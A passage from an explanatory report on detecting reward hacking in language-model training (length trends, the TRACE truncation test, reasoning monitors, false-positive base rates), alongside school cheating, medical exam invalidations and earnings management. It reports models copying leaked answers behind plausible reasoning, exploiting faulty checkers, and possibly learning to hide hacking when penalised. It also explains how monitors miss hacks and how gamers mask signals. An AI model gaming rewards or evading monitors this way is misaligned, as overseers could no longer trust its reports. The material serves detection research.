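Even a widening gap can mislead if the mix of questions the model gets wrong changes. Suppose a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard questions wrong, using 400 tokens on each easy one and 1,000 on each hard one. Its wrong answers average 700 tokens. If it learns to solve the easy questions, that average rises to 1,000 even though no answer has become longer. Developers can avoid this by tracking a fixed set of questions, grouped by how often the model solved them before training.

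Longer answers can also have a mix of causes. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers grew even on questions that the model always got right. GRPO gives every answer to such a question an advantage of zero, so these questions don't directly train the model to write longer answers. The paper attributes the growth to practice on hard problems, which makes words such as "wait" and "however" more likely on all problems. These words often start another round of checking, which helps on hard problems but is wasted effort on easy ones. In this case, the reward is not badly designed, and the model is not exploiting a flaw in it.

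### Measuring missing effort with TRACE

A model can also get a high reward with too little work. If the correct answer to a maths problem has leaked into the prompt, the model can copy it and still write a page of plausible working. The text may be as long as a solution the model worked out itself, so readers can't reliably detect the shortcut from its length or content.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a test called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) to detect when a model is gaming its reward. The test is based on the assumption that exploiting a flaw usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. If so, a model that is gaming the reward should be able to give a rewarded answer long before the end of its written reasoning.

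The test takes one finished answer and cuts its reasoning at several points, such as after the first 25%, 50% and 75%. At each cut, it adds the markers that end the reasoning and begin the final answer, to make the model answer immediately. For maths problems, the researchers sampled five such answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. For programming problems, they took one program at each cut and recorded the share of tests it passed, or full marks if it exploited the flaw. The TRACE score is the area under the curve when the average reward is plotted against the share of reasoning kept.

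The table gives an invented example with five cuts.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

Both answers earn full reward at the end, but the honest model needs most of its reasoning to reach its answer, while the other model has its answer at the start.

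The researchers treated a TRACE score as suspicious if it exceeded the model's average score before reinforcement learning. They assumed that the model was not yet exploiting the flaw at that stage. Since it could solve mainly the easier problems, its average should reflect genuine solutions that need relatively little reasoning. A higher score on harder problems later in training suggests a shortcut.

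### How TRACE compared with reading the reasoning

Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested the method on maths and programming problems to which they had added flaws. In one maths setting, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as the problem's number. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as correct. In one programming setting, the prompt contained the solution, with an instruction not to use it or, if the model did use it, to admit cheating. In the other programming setting, the checker accepted any program that contained the word "else".

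The written reasoning could look sound even when the model gave a different final answer from the one it had reached. One problem asked for the most carrots a horse could earn by moving around a chessboard, and the answer disguised in the prompt was 0. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then gave 0 as the maximum. With the faulty checker, a model calculated 22 and submitted −22.

The researchers identified hacked answers by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. Where the checker was faulty, they rescored the same answers with a corrected one. They compared TRACE with monitors, which were language models that read the full reasoning and judged whether it solved the problem. The monitors had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for programming, much larger than most of the models they were checking.

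The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers report that TRACE improved on the monitors by more than 65% in maths and more than 30% in programming. In a test on answers from a single model, with and without the leaked solutions, TRACE had an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in maths, against about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE was much better than the monitor in programming, but still a modest detector. If its precision and recall were both 0.6, four out of ten flags would be false and it would miss four out of ten hacks.

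TRACE also worked when only some of the training problems had a flaw. In one run, about 25% of the problems contained a leaked answer. In another, the checker accepted negative numbers for half of the problems. TRACE's F1 score exceeded 0.8 soon after the models began to exploit these flaws, while the monitor's score remained lower.

Reading the reasoning worked better when the model had to do some work to use the shortcut. When the researchers replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to do the sum in its reasoning, where the monitor could detect it. This suggests the two methods are complementary.

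Wang, Joshi and colleagues also claim that TRACE can uncover unknown flaws. They sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the leaked answers, but not when they sorted by the monitor's verdicts instead. However, they had already told the model in the prompt that hacked cases usually have hints at the beginning of the question. The trial therefore shows that TRACE separated the two kinds of answer well, but gives little evidence that a developer who did not know what to look for would have found the flaw.

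### Where TRACE would misjudge honest answers

The clearest problem with TRACE is that it could flag honest answers to easy questions. A capable model can multiply 7 by 8 without any written reasoning, so it would answer correctly at every cut and get a TRACE score near 1. The researchers kept only hard maths problems in their data, so their results do not show how often this would happen. Because the threshold is an average, honest answers to questions that need less reasoning than usual could easily score above it.

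Questions with few possible answers cause similar trouble, because a model can guess on a multiple-choice test and write a justification afterwards. The researchers found that models trained on such questions relied less on their reasoning. A high score would then correctly show that the reasoning had not produced the answer, but it would not show that the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

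Longer answers can raise the score too. Suppose an honest model works out the answer after 400 of its 500 tokens and gets no reward if it has to answer earlier, which gives it a TRACE score of 0.2. If training then teaches it to write another 500 tokens checking its work, it reaches the answer after 40% of the text and its score rises to 0.6, although finding the answer took just as much work. The researchers suggest measuring this effect by comparing the model before and after training on questions known to have no flaw, but they did not test this correction.

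TRACE can also miss hacking. If the model already exploits the flaw before training, the threshold will be too high. If the model writes no reasoning, TRACE has nothing to cut. This happened with the smallest model in one of the programming settings, so the researchers had to leave that model out.

### Tracking one feature at a time

Length and missing effort each indicate only some exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot keep up by tracking individual surface features. It compares this approach to "whack-a-mole", because a model that loses one exploit can move on to another that nobody is measuring. For example, a length monitor would not detect answers that flatter the user, or most of the biases that the CHERRL experiments planted in a judge.

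*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting one bias in a reward model can lead training to exploit others. Reward models often rely on several features that tend to occur together and are loosely related to quality. If developers correct only the bias towards length, training can push the model harder towards the other features, most likely agreement with the user and expressions of confidence. Measured answer length would then improve while the model continued to game the reward in another way.

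In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues call for more general measures that work without developers naming the exploit in advance. A common one is the distance between the trained model and its starting point, but this doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. In the TRACE experiments, the distance increased in much the same way for hacking and honest models. The survey therefore favours signals from inside the network. One method tracks activity in the model's final layer, where a sharp fall may mean that the model is no longer using the question and is relying on a template that earns reward.

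It is hard to show that these measures would do better against new exploits. According to the survey, testing a detector on a fixed collection of known hacks cannot show whether it would catch an unfamiliar one. Many internal measures also require access to the network or additional training, while any developer can calculate length from an ordinary log.

According to the survey, tracking features such as length does help with known weaknesses. As a first check, a developer could plot length at every step, split by difficulty and correctness, and investigate when one of the lines changes direction. TRACE takes more compute because it needs extra answers at every cut, so it makes sense to run it on a sample. That sample should include periods when length looks normal, because in the TRACE experiments length changed in a similar way whether or not the model was hacking.

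## Why honest performers are flagged

TRACE would probably flag a capable model that answers an easy question honestly, and the other methods produce similar false positives. These errors matter more when gaming is rare, because honest cases then far outnumber gamed ones, and even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### Base rates

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a flag, the share of flagged cases in which gaming occurred:

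precision = (b × d) / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of gamed cases the detector flags, and f is the false positive rate, the share of honest cases it flags. Suppose d is 55% and f is 2%. If 4.5% of classes cheat, precision is 0.02475 / (0.02475 + 0.0191), or about 56%. If only 1% cheat, precision falls to about 22%, although d and f are unchanged. The table shows the results for 10,000 classes.

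| Share of classes that cheat | Cheating classes flagged | Honest classes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 248 | 191 | 56% |
| 1% | 55 | 198 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 5 or 6 | 200 | 3% |

Both error rates are based on Jacob and Levitt's simulations, in which half of a class got six extra answers right. The 2% applies to simulated strong teachers with unusually large gains, so it is only for illustration. Jacob and Levitt's method would flag about 1 in 1,000 ordinary honest classes on a given test, so the real flags in Chicago were more reliable than the table suggests.

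The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of gaming after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is 0.55 / 0.02 = 27.5. If 1% of classes cheat, the odds that a class cheated are 1 to 99 before the flag and 27.5 to 99 after it, which is again a probability of about 22%.

Reward hacking can be so rare that most flagged rollouts are honest. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes an audit of 4,352 rollouts that confirmed hacking in four. In Shihab and colleagues' study, six detectors combined caught about 82% of hacked episodes and flagged about 6% of honest ones. At those rates, they would catch about three of the four hacked rollouts and flag about 260 honest ones. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, so several flags on one task would deserve more attention than the same number spread across many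 tasks.

### Chance flags across many cases

An investigator who checks enough honest cases will find some extraordinary results by chance. If results follow a bell curve, each honest case has a 0.135% chance of being more than three standard deviations above average, so a rule that flags every result above that threshold would flag 13 or 14 of 10,000 honest cases. If another ten cases were gamed and the rule caught them all, more than half of its flags would still be false.

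The number of comparisons can be much larger than the number of people. A search for copying among 200 pupils compares 19,900 pairs. If an honest pair has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking suspicious, the search will still flag about 20 pairs even when nobody has copied. Repeated checks also produce false flags. If the three-standard-deviation rule is applied at each of 1,000 training steps, and the random variation at each step is independent, it has a 74% chance of flagging an honest run at least once.

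Investigators can flag fewer honest performers by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more gaming. To have only a 1% chance of flagging even one of 10,000 honest cases, they would need a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations above the honest average. If gaming raised results to an average of four standard deviations above the honest average, with the same spread, the original rule would catch 84% of gamed cases and the stricter one only 23%.

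### Exceptional results and unsuitable baselines

A stricter threshold gives less protection to honest performers who are exceptional. Ability, a better method or unusual circumstances can put their results in the same tail of the distribution as gamed ones. The M-score, for example, can flag a company simply because its sales have grown by 80%.

In the invented school district described earlier, schools gained 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the district flagged gains above 11. Suppose a few schools adopt a much better way of teaching maths and gain 8 points a year on average, with the same standard deviation. About 16% of them will be flagged in a given year, more than 100 times the rate for ordinary schools.

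More data can make this worse. If the district averages each school's gains over four years, and the year-to-year variation is random, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 and the threshold to 6.5. The rule still flags only 0.135% of ordinary schools, but it now flags 84% of the schools with the better method. Averaging reduces the noise but not the real difference between the two groups, which the district's baseline does not account for.

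A similar problem arises when testing companies look for candidates who share wrong answers. Suppose two candidates get the same 20 multiple-choice questions wrong, and two typical candidates would choose the same wrong answer on such a question 30% of the time. The chance of 13 or more matches is about 1 in 800. But if the two had the same teacher and learned the same mistaken methods, they might match half the time. The chance of 13 or more matches would be about 1 in 8, even without copying.

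### The Garfield High School calculus exam

In 1982, 18 students at Garfield High School, a poor public school in East Los Angeles, took the Advanced Placement calculus exam, and all of them passed. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exam, said that similar answers from 14 of the students suggested possible cheating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *His Calculus Class Adds Up to Winners*. Twelve students retook the exam and all passed, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The testing service accepted the results.

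The students' teacher, Jaime Escalante, went on to build a calculus programme that few schools could rival, according to Reason (2002). In one later year, more than 17% of the Latino students who took the calculus exams nationwide were from Garfield. The programme's continued success makes it less likely that the 1982 results were a fluke.

But the flag may have been partly right. Jay Mathews, a journalist who wrote a book about Escalante, later reported evidence that some of the students had copied on one question of the original exam, where several made the same unlikely mistakes. If he was right, those students had copied an answer but also knew enough calculus to pass without it. The retest was good evidence of the students' ability, but it couldn't show how they had produced each answer the first time.

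### Medical licensing scores linked to Nepal

In early 2024 the National Board of Medical Examiners invalidated the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) scores of hundreds of medical graduates linked to Nepal. Doctors must pass the exam to practise in the United States. The USMLE programme said it had found a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal, which could mean that candidates had seen confidential questions in advance. It allowed the graduates to take a new exam or ask for a review, but only after their scores had been invalidated.

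According to The Hospitalist, more than 2,700 people signed a petition objecting that the programme's public statement cast doubt on the large majority of Nepali doctors, who had succeeded honestly. Latika Giri, a medical graduate from Kathmandu, sued the Board on 12 February. According to MDedge's *Nepali IMG Sues NBME for Invalidating USMLE Scores in Cheating Scandal*, her lawsuit claimed that the Board had broken its own procedures and had unlawfully discriminated by invalidating scores because of the candidates' association with Nepal.

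On 23 February Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores temporarily. MDedge reported that the decision affected 832 graduates. Cooper gave the most weight to public safety, because candidates who lacked the necessary knowledge might otherwise start treating patients. He was ruling on an emergency request, so the decision did not establish that any particular candidate had cheated.

Strong evidence that a group cheated can still leave doubt about which members did. Suppose 80% of the 832 candidates had seen the questions in advance. The evidence of a leak would probably be overwhelming, but invalidating every score would penalise about 166 honest people. To identify them, the Board would need evidence about each candidate, such as whether they did much better on reused questions than on new ones.

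The choice of baseline matters too. Candidates from the same medical schools may have used the same legitimate revision materials, which would make their answers more alike than those of candidates in general. Comparing them with Nepali candidates from before the suspected leak would allow for this, as long as training and revision materials had not changed since then.

### What false flags cost

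Cooper's ruling reflected the high cost of letting an unqualified doctor practise. In other fields the cost of false flags can be the larger concern. Beneish and Patrick Vorst compared seven fraud models in *The Costs of Fraud Prediction Errors*. They set the benefit of catching frauds against the cost of flagging honest companies:

net benefit = frauds caught × benefit per fraud − honest companies flagged × cost per false flag

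The Kelley School of Business illustrates the problem with 10,000 listed companies, of which 60 are fraudulent. The newer models catch 42 of the frauds (70%) but also flag 3,976 honest companies (40%), so only about 1% of the flagged companies are fraudulent. With about 95 false flags for every fraud caught, using the models is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a fraud is more than 95 times the cost of a false flag.

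If auditors spent $200,000 (an invented figure) investigating each honest company flagged, they would spend about $795 million in total, or $19 million for every fraud caught. They would lose money unless catching a fraud was worth more than that to them. According to the university, auditors don't use the newer models because they would have to investigate every flagged company carefully.

The newer models caught nearly twice as many frauds as the M-score. If the M-score catches 24 of the 60 frauds and flags 17% of honest companies, which is roughly consistent with Beneish's figures, it produces about 1,690 false flags. The newer models would then catch 18 more frauds but produce almost 2,300 more false flags. That is about 127 false flags for each additional fraud, which is worse than their overall ratio of 95 to 1.

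Beneish recalls that accounting firms' lawyers resisted fraud models because they feared lawsuits over false positives. Investors have less to fear because they can avoid a flagged company's shares without accusing it of anything. This may help explain why Beneish and Vorst found the M-score the most economically viable model for investors. A cutoff that suits an investor could therefore be far too low for an auditor.

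### Honest jumps in training reward

During training, a sudden jump in reward can come from the model learning the required answer format. The training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave equal weight to accuracy and to the correct use of tags around the model's reasoning. If each is worth up to 1 point, a model that starts using the tags every time gains a full point without solving any more problems.

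Format can also affect measured accuracy, because a scoring program may look for the answer only in a certain place. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared a model rewarded only for the format of its maths solutions with one rewarded for correct answers. Their scores on two maths benchmarks rose almost identically for the first 15 training steps, and format accounted for about 85% of the improvement in this phase. The model rewarded only for format barely improved after that, even after 100 steps.

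*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) shows how much a measured gain can depend on the scoring program. Researchers gave a model 500 science questions before and after reinforcement learning. The same outputs showed a gain of 30.6 percentage points when the program recognised only answers in a special box, but 9.8 points when it also recognised answers in ordinary sentences. About two-thirds of the apparent gain therefore came from where the model wrote its answers.

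*Learning on the Job* (2025) suggests a way to separate the two effects. It assumes that an answer the scorer cannot read is no more likely to be based on correct reasoning than one it can read. In that case,

share of answers with correct reasoning ≤ share marked correct / share the scorer can read

Suppose the share of answers marked correct jumps from 30% to 54%, while the share that the scorer can read rises from 50% to 90%. Among the readable answers, 60% are marked correct both before and after, so better formatting could explain the whole jump.

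A model that learns the format its developers asked for is not gaming the measure, but its higher reward can mislead them about its ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns of runs in which the format reward steadily raises the total reward while accuracy stays flat. Developers can spot this by plotting the format and accuracy rewards separately.

Developers can also cause a jump by changing the mix of tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy problems in each batch rises from 50% to 80%, the average success rate jumps from 50% to 68%, although the model has not improved. Separate plots of the success rates for easy and hard problems would stay flat.

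A higher learning rate can make a model's success rate rise faster even when the model isn't gaming the measure. If the odds of solving a problem grow by 2% per step, a model takes about 222 steps to go from a 10% to a 90% success rate. At 4% per step, it takes about 112. Reviewers can check a log of changes to the training settings to see whether the curve steepened just after such a change.

Repairing a faulty scorer can produce an even sharper jump. A scorer that compares text might mark 0.5 wrong when the expected answer is 1/2, and *What Broke & Why* recommends comparing values instead. If the faulty scorer rejected a fifth of the correct answers, fixing it would raise the measured success rate from 40% to 50%. To check whether the repair caused the jump, developers can score the same saved rollouts with both versions of the scorer.

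A real skill is hardest to distinguish from hacking when the model acquires it suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles based on an old computer game, in which a program has to sort robots by the coloured symbols on their tapes. They wrote the puzzles in a new programming language so that the model could not have already seen solutions. At the start of training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

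Sun and colleagues first gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed. This helped it get started, but its programs still almost never passed every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The trained model could also solve the 100 puzzles held back for testing, so it probably had not just memorised answers to the training puzzles.

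The curve looks like that of a spreading exploit because the training method amplifies rare successes in the same way, whether or not they are honest.

On long problems, steady improvement in the individual steps can also look like a sudden breakthrough. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes only about 1 solution in 1,250. At 90% per step, it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of training on problems of mixed length. When each new length is much harder than the last, the reward for it stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

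### False alarms on honest model work

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) is one of the few studies that measure how often reward-hacking detectors flag honest work. In one experiment, a small model submitted 288 pieces of work without being prompted to cheat. Of these, 113 were honest successes, 162 were honest failures and only four were attempts to exploit the scoring. In the other nine, the model padded the scope of its work.

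One version of an 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged 39 of the honest successes (35%) and 77 of the honest failures (48%). Another version flagged 26% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Both versions flagged many successes, so the monitor was not simply mistaking failure for cheating. Even if the first version had caught all four exploits and all nine cases of padding, only about 10% of its flags would have been correct.

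A smaller monitor, with 3 billion parameters, flagged only two of the successes and three of the failures. Those low counts are impressive only if it also caught most exploits, because a monitor that flags almost nothing will always have a low false positive rate. In an earlier experiment, a monitor based on Google's Gemini model flagged one of 35 honest failures and none of nine honest successes. With only nine successes, the true false positive rate for successful work could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

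The CHERRL experiments include false alarms in the honest early part of some runs. Claude Code, using Claude Opus, dated the start of hacking in one run to step 121 instead of the reference onset at step 301, because the formatting had changed. Using Claude Haiku, it dated another run's onset to step 158 instead of 460, because the answers were getting longer. Length and formatting often change during honest training, so a developer who stopped either run at the first alert would have stopped it too early. The experiments don't provide a false positive rate for complete runs without hacking.

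*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on what a monitor can detect from the scorer's verdicts. Two training runs can have identical answers and scores even though every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. A monitor that sees only the answers and scores must flag both runs equally often, so its detection rate equals its false positive rate and the likelihood ratio is 1. A monitor can do better only with other information about which answers are correct, such as a reference reward or a person's judgement.

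### Acting fairly on a flag

An independent second signal can make a flag much more reliable. In the earlier example, where 1% of classes cheat, one flag with a likelihood ratio of 27.5 gives a precision of 22%. If a second signal has the same error rates and is unrelated to the first in both honest and cheating classes, the odds that a class flagged by both is cheating are 756 to 99, which raises precision to 88%.

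If both signals have the same innocent cause, the second adds much less. Suppose good teaching produces both, so that half of the honest classes with the first signal also have the second, compared with 55% of the cheating classes. The second signal's likelihood ratio is then 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1, and precision rises only from 22% to 23%. Investigators therefore need to check how often the signals occur together in honest cases before counting them as separate evidence.

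A second test can show whether the result holds up. Pupils can take a supervised exam of similar difficulty, alongside comparison classes that show how far honest scores would normally fall, as in Chicago. For a model, developers can rescore its answers with a more trusted scorer or retrain it without the suspected flaw.

Repeating the detector's analysis also helps. In the CHERRL experiments, the two fixed monitors' estimates of the onset typically had standard deviations of around 120 and 160 steps across repeated checks of the same run, compared with about 8 for the best detection agent. Wang and colleagues say a convincing report should show that the shortcut was rare or absent at first, then rose sharply in frequency, and continued to earn reward afterwards.

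People accused of gaming need a chance to respond, because they may know an innocent explanation the investigators have not considered. A teacher can describe a new way of teaching, and a company can explain why its customers are taking longer to pay. To respond properly, they need to see the evidence and know what baseline the investigators used.

According to Giri's lawsuit, the medical board normally tells candidates about its suspicions, lets them provide information and allows them to appeal, while treating their scores as valid throughout. This protects honest candidates from losing a job or training place before anyone has heard their case, but a candidate who cheated could begin treating patients during the process. Where that risk justifies suspending a result first, a prompt hearing is even more important, because an honest candidate is already being harmed by the mistake.

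## How gamers avoid leaving signals

People accused of gaming need to know how a test works before they can respond to its result, but the same knowledge helps others avoid detection. Masking means gaming a measure while keeping the known signals below their thresholds. Teachers and managers can do this by keeping each gain small, varying the pattern or switching to a method the test does not cover.

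The simplest way to avoid detection is to keep the gains small. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, a teacher who changed three answers for a quarter of the class almost always escaped detection. Similarly, a manager can overstate profit slightly every year instead of heavily in one year.

Varying the method helps gamers evade tests that look for repetition. A teacher who knows that investigators search for identical blocks of answers can change the answers to different questions for different pupils. A manager can inflate receivables one year and slow depreciation the next, so that no single ratio stays unusual for long. People can also invent numbers that fit Benford's law. But avoiding one warning sign can create another, as when Madoff reported modest returns that were suspiciously smooth.

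Gamers can remove the signal entirely by switching methods. Suppose a company is about to miss its profit target by $1 million. If it invents a sale, accruals rise by $1 million. If it cancels $1 million of advertising instead, profit and cash both rise by $1 million and accruals stay the same, so a test based on accruals will not flag it. Sales may fall next year, but nothing in this year's accounts is false. Managers can also turn existing accruals into cash, for example by selling customers' unpaid bills to a bank.

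Penalising detected reward hacking during training can also teach a model to hide it. Baker and co-authors described this risk in 2025, and Deng and colleagues give it as a reason for trying to predict hacking in advance.

### Slow gaming and running totals

In the invented district, honest schools gain 2 points a year on average and the threshold is 11. Suppose one school alters answer sheets to add 5 points, or 1.67 standard deviations, to its gain every year. If its real gain were always average, it would report a gain of 7 points each year and the rule would never flag it. Because real gains vary, the school would cross the threshold about 9% of the time, and it would have a 62% chance of going five years without being flagged.

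A running total can detect small excesses that persist. Factories have long used this method, called a cumulative sum, to notice slight but lasting faults in production. For each school, the district calculates

totalₜ = max(0, totalₜ₋₁ + excessₜ − 0.8)

The district keeps a running total for each school. Each year it adds the number of standard deviations by which the school's gain is above the honest average, then subtracts 0.8 to stop ordinary variation from building up. The total never falls below zero, so a school cannot use bad years to offset later gaming. The district flags a school when its total passes 4.

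| Year | Reported gain | Reported score minus true score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 7 | 25 | 4.33 |

The total passes 4 in the fifth year. With random variation in the real gains, the average delay is slightly over five years. The falsification has to grow because each year's gain starts from an already inflated score.

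If honest gains follow a bell curve and vary independently from year to year, the running total flags an average honest school about once every 3,000 years, and the yearly rule flags one about once every 740 years. If a district with 1,000 honest schools added the running total to its yearly rule, it could expect about one more false positive every three years.

As with averaging over several years, the larger harm is to honest schools that teach unusually well. A school that gains 8 points a year would exceed the threshold after about four years, sooner than the cheating school.

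A five-year delay also means most of the pupils, and perhaps the teachers responsible, have left by the time the district investigates. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 would catch the cheating school about a year earlier, but it would flag average honest schools five times as often.

### Managers who would cut real spending

Company managers say openly that they would change how they run the business to meet a profit target. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. They asked what a company might do, within accounting rules, if it seemed likely near the end of a quarter that it would miss its target.

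| Action | Executives who agreed their company might do it |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and so on | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small loss of value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue this quarter instead of next, if either is justified | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21.3% |
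| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

A company's accounts may show that it cut research, but not whether it did so to meet a target or because it had run out of good ideas. Graham and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking executives about a hypothetical project. It would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%, so it was worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still match analysts' forecasts exactly, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them. The project was the same in both cases, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

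In a 2003 survey by Graham and colleagues, executives preferred to manage profit through operating decisions, such as cutting advertising, rather than by adjusting the accounts. One finance chief said that auditors can question a company's accounting choices but cannot readily challenge ordinary business decisions, a reason consistent with trying to avoid detection. The survey does not show how common this motive is. Because the Enron scandal was recent, executives may also have been more willing to admit to cutting advertising than to adjusting the accounts. Some of the preference probably has nothing to do with avoiding detection, since Graham and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which managers considered operating decisions the more ethical way to manage profit.

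Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and they may not do what they said they would. A single survey also cannot show whether managers had changed their methods.

### The disputed shift after Sarbanes-Oxley

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined whether companies changed how they manipulated earnings around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A 2007 draft used 87,217 annual results from 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. It treated the unexplained part of accruals as the sign of accrual manipulation, the kind of measure that performed poorly in the work on the F-score.

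They looked for manipulation of real operations in three places: cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, which includes research and advertising. For discretionary spending the calculation was

abnormal spending = actual spending − (k₁ + k₂ × last year's sales)

They estimated k₁ and k₂ from companies in the same industry and year, after dividing each figure by the company's assets. Suppose companies in an industry typically spend $2 million plus 10% of last year's sales. A company with $100 million in sales last year would be expected to spend $12 million, so if it spends $9 million, its abnormal spending is −$3 million. Cohen and colleagues used last year's sales because a manager who inflated this year's sales would raise the estimate of normal spending and make actual spending look abnormally low.

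After the Act, signs of manipulation through accruals declined and signs of manipulation through real operations increased. Cohen and colleagues allowed for economic growth, company size, the choice of auditor and executives' pay. They also looked at companies with an obvious motive to manipulate: those that had narrowly avoided a loss, narrowly matched or beaten the previous year's profit, or met analysts' forecasts or beaten them by no more than a cent. These companies relied less on accruals and more on real operations than similar companies had before the Act.

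The timing does not show that the Act caused the change. The scandals had also made investors, auditors and regulators more vigilant, and Cohen and colleagues do not credit the Act alone. Their combined measure of real manipulation had already risen in 2000 and 2001, before the Act. Companies that narrowly met their targets also scored lower on that measure than other companies, both before and after 2002, which would be surprising if they had met those targets by cutting real spending.

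The combined measure is hard to interpret. The draft simply adds the three components, but manipulation should raise production costs and lower discretionary spending, so the two partly cancel out. Both moved in the expected direction after the Act. Cash flow was also unusually high. Spending cuts could explain that, but the other two methods Cohen and colleagues considered, price discounts and overproduction, would normally reduce it.

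Later researchers disagree about the shift. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) had mixed success replicating the original results. It supported many of the conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices in the analysis. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose, 2021) covered 1996 to 2018 and found that manipulation of real operations fell after the new regulations instead of rising. Manipulation through accruals fell at first but later returned to its earlier level.

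Judging by the survey, many managers would probably change real operations to meet a target. It remains uncertain whether the Act led them to do so more often.

### Companies that write for machines

As chief executive of the investment company Man Group, Luke Ellis took coaching to avoid words and phrases that trading algorithms might react to. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated whether companies adapt their official reports in the same way. Automated programs accounted for 39% of downloads of these reports from the SEC's website in 2003 and 78% in 2016.

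Many of the programs that investors use to read company reports judge tone by counting negative words. Researchers had long used a general-purpose dictionary from Harvard, which treats words such as "liability" as negative even though they are usually neutral in accounts. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. The list became standard in investors' software, so companies now knew which words to avoid.

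In a 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues used about 325,000 annual and quarterly reports to compare companies whose reports attracted many machine downloads with companies whose reports attracted few. Until 2011, the two groups' use of words from the new list, relative to the Harvard dictionary, followed similar trends. After that, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with about one fewer listed word per 1,000, compared with an average of about 16.

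The Harvard dictionary served as a control. If the companies had had less bad news, they should have used fewer negative words from both lists. But their use of Harvard's negative words did not fall, and in one version of the analysis it rose, perhaps because writers were replacing words on the other list with synonyms.

The change was greater at companies that would soon need outside finance, which had more to gain from a positive tone. It was smaller at companies with a high risk of lawsuits, for which misleading optimism could be expensive. After Google released BERT, a language model that scores whole sentences, in 2018, reports from companies whose investors were better equipped to use AI also became less negative by BERT's measure.

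This study separates adaptation from other causes better than the other two because it has a dated rule, a comparison group and a control dictionary. But companies with many machine downloads tend to be large and heavily traded, and their advisers may have adopted the new list to please human readers. Loughran and McDonald's paper had also circulated since 2009, which makes the starting date less exact. The effect is small, and choosing a milder word is gaming only if it makes the company's position sound better than it is.

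### What limits masking

Masking usually reduces how much a gamer can gain. A school that knew about the running total could limit itself to adding 0.8 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, to its gain each year. Its total would then have no upward trend, and it would take about 27 years on average to be flagged. But the school would give up more than half of the 5 points a year it was adding before.

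A stricter test of accruals could reduce what managers gain from gaming but increase the harm to shareholders if managers respond by cutting useful research. Cancelling such research can cost shareholders more than an accounting adjustment of the same size.

Investigators can make masking harder by combining several weakly related signals, because hiding one may expose another. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells 100,000 units a year. Making 125,000 units instead of 100,000 lowers the fixed cost assigned to each unit from $100 to $80. The 25,000 unsold units then keep $2 million of fixed cost in inventory, which raises profit by the same amount. No entry is false, but inventory and accruals both rise, and either could draw attention.

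A gamer with a 70% chance of escaping each of three independent tests has a 34% chance of escaping all three. But if each test has a 1% false positive rate, about 3% of honest performers will fail at least one.

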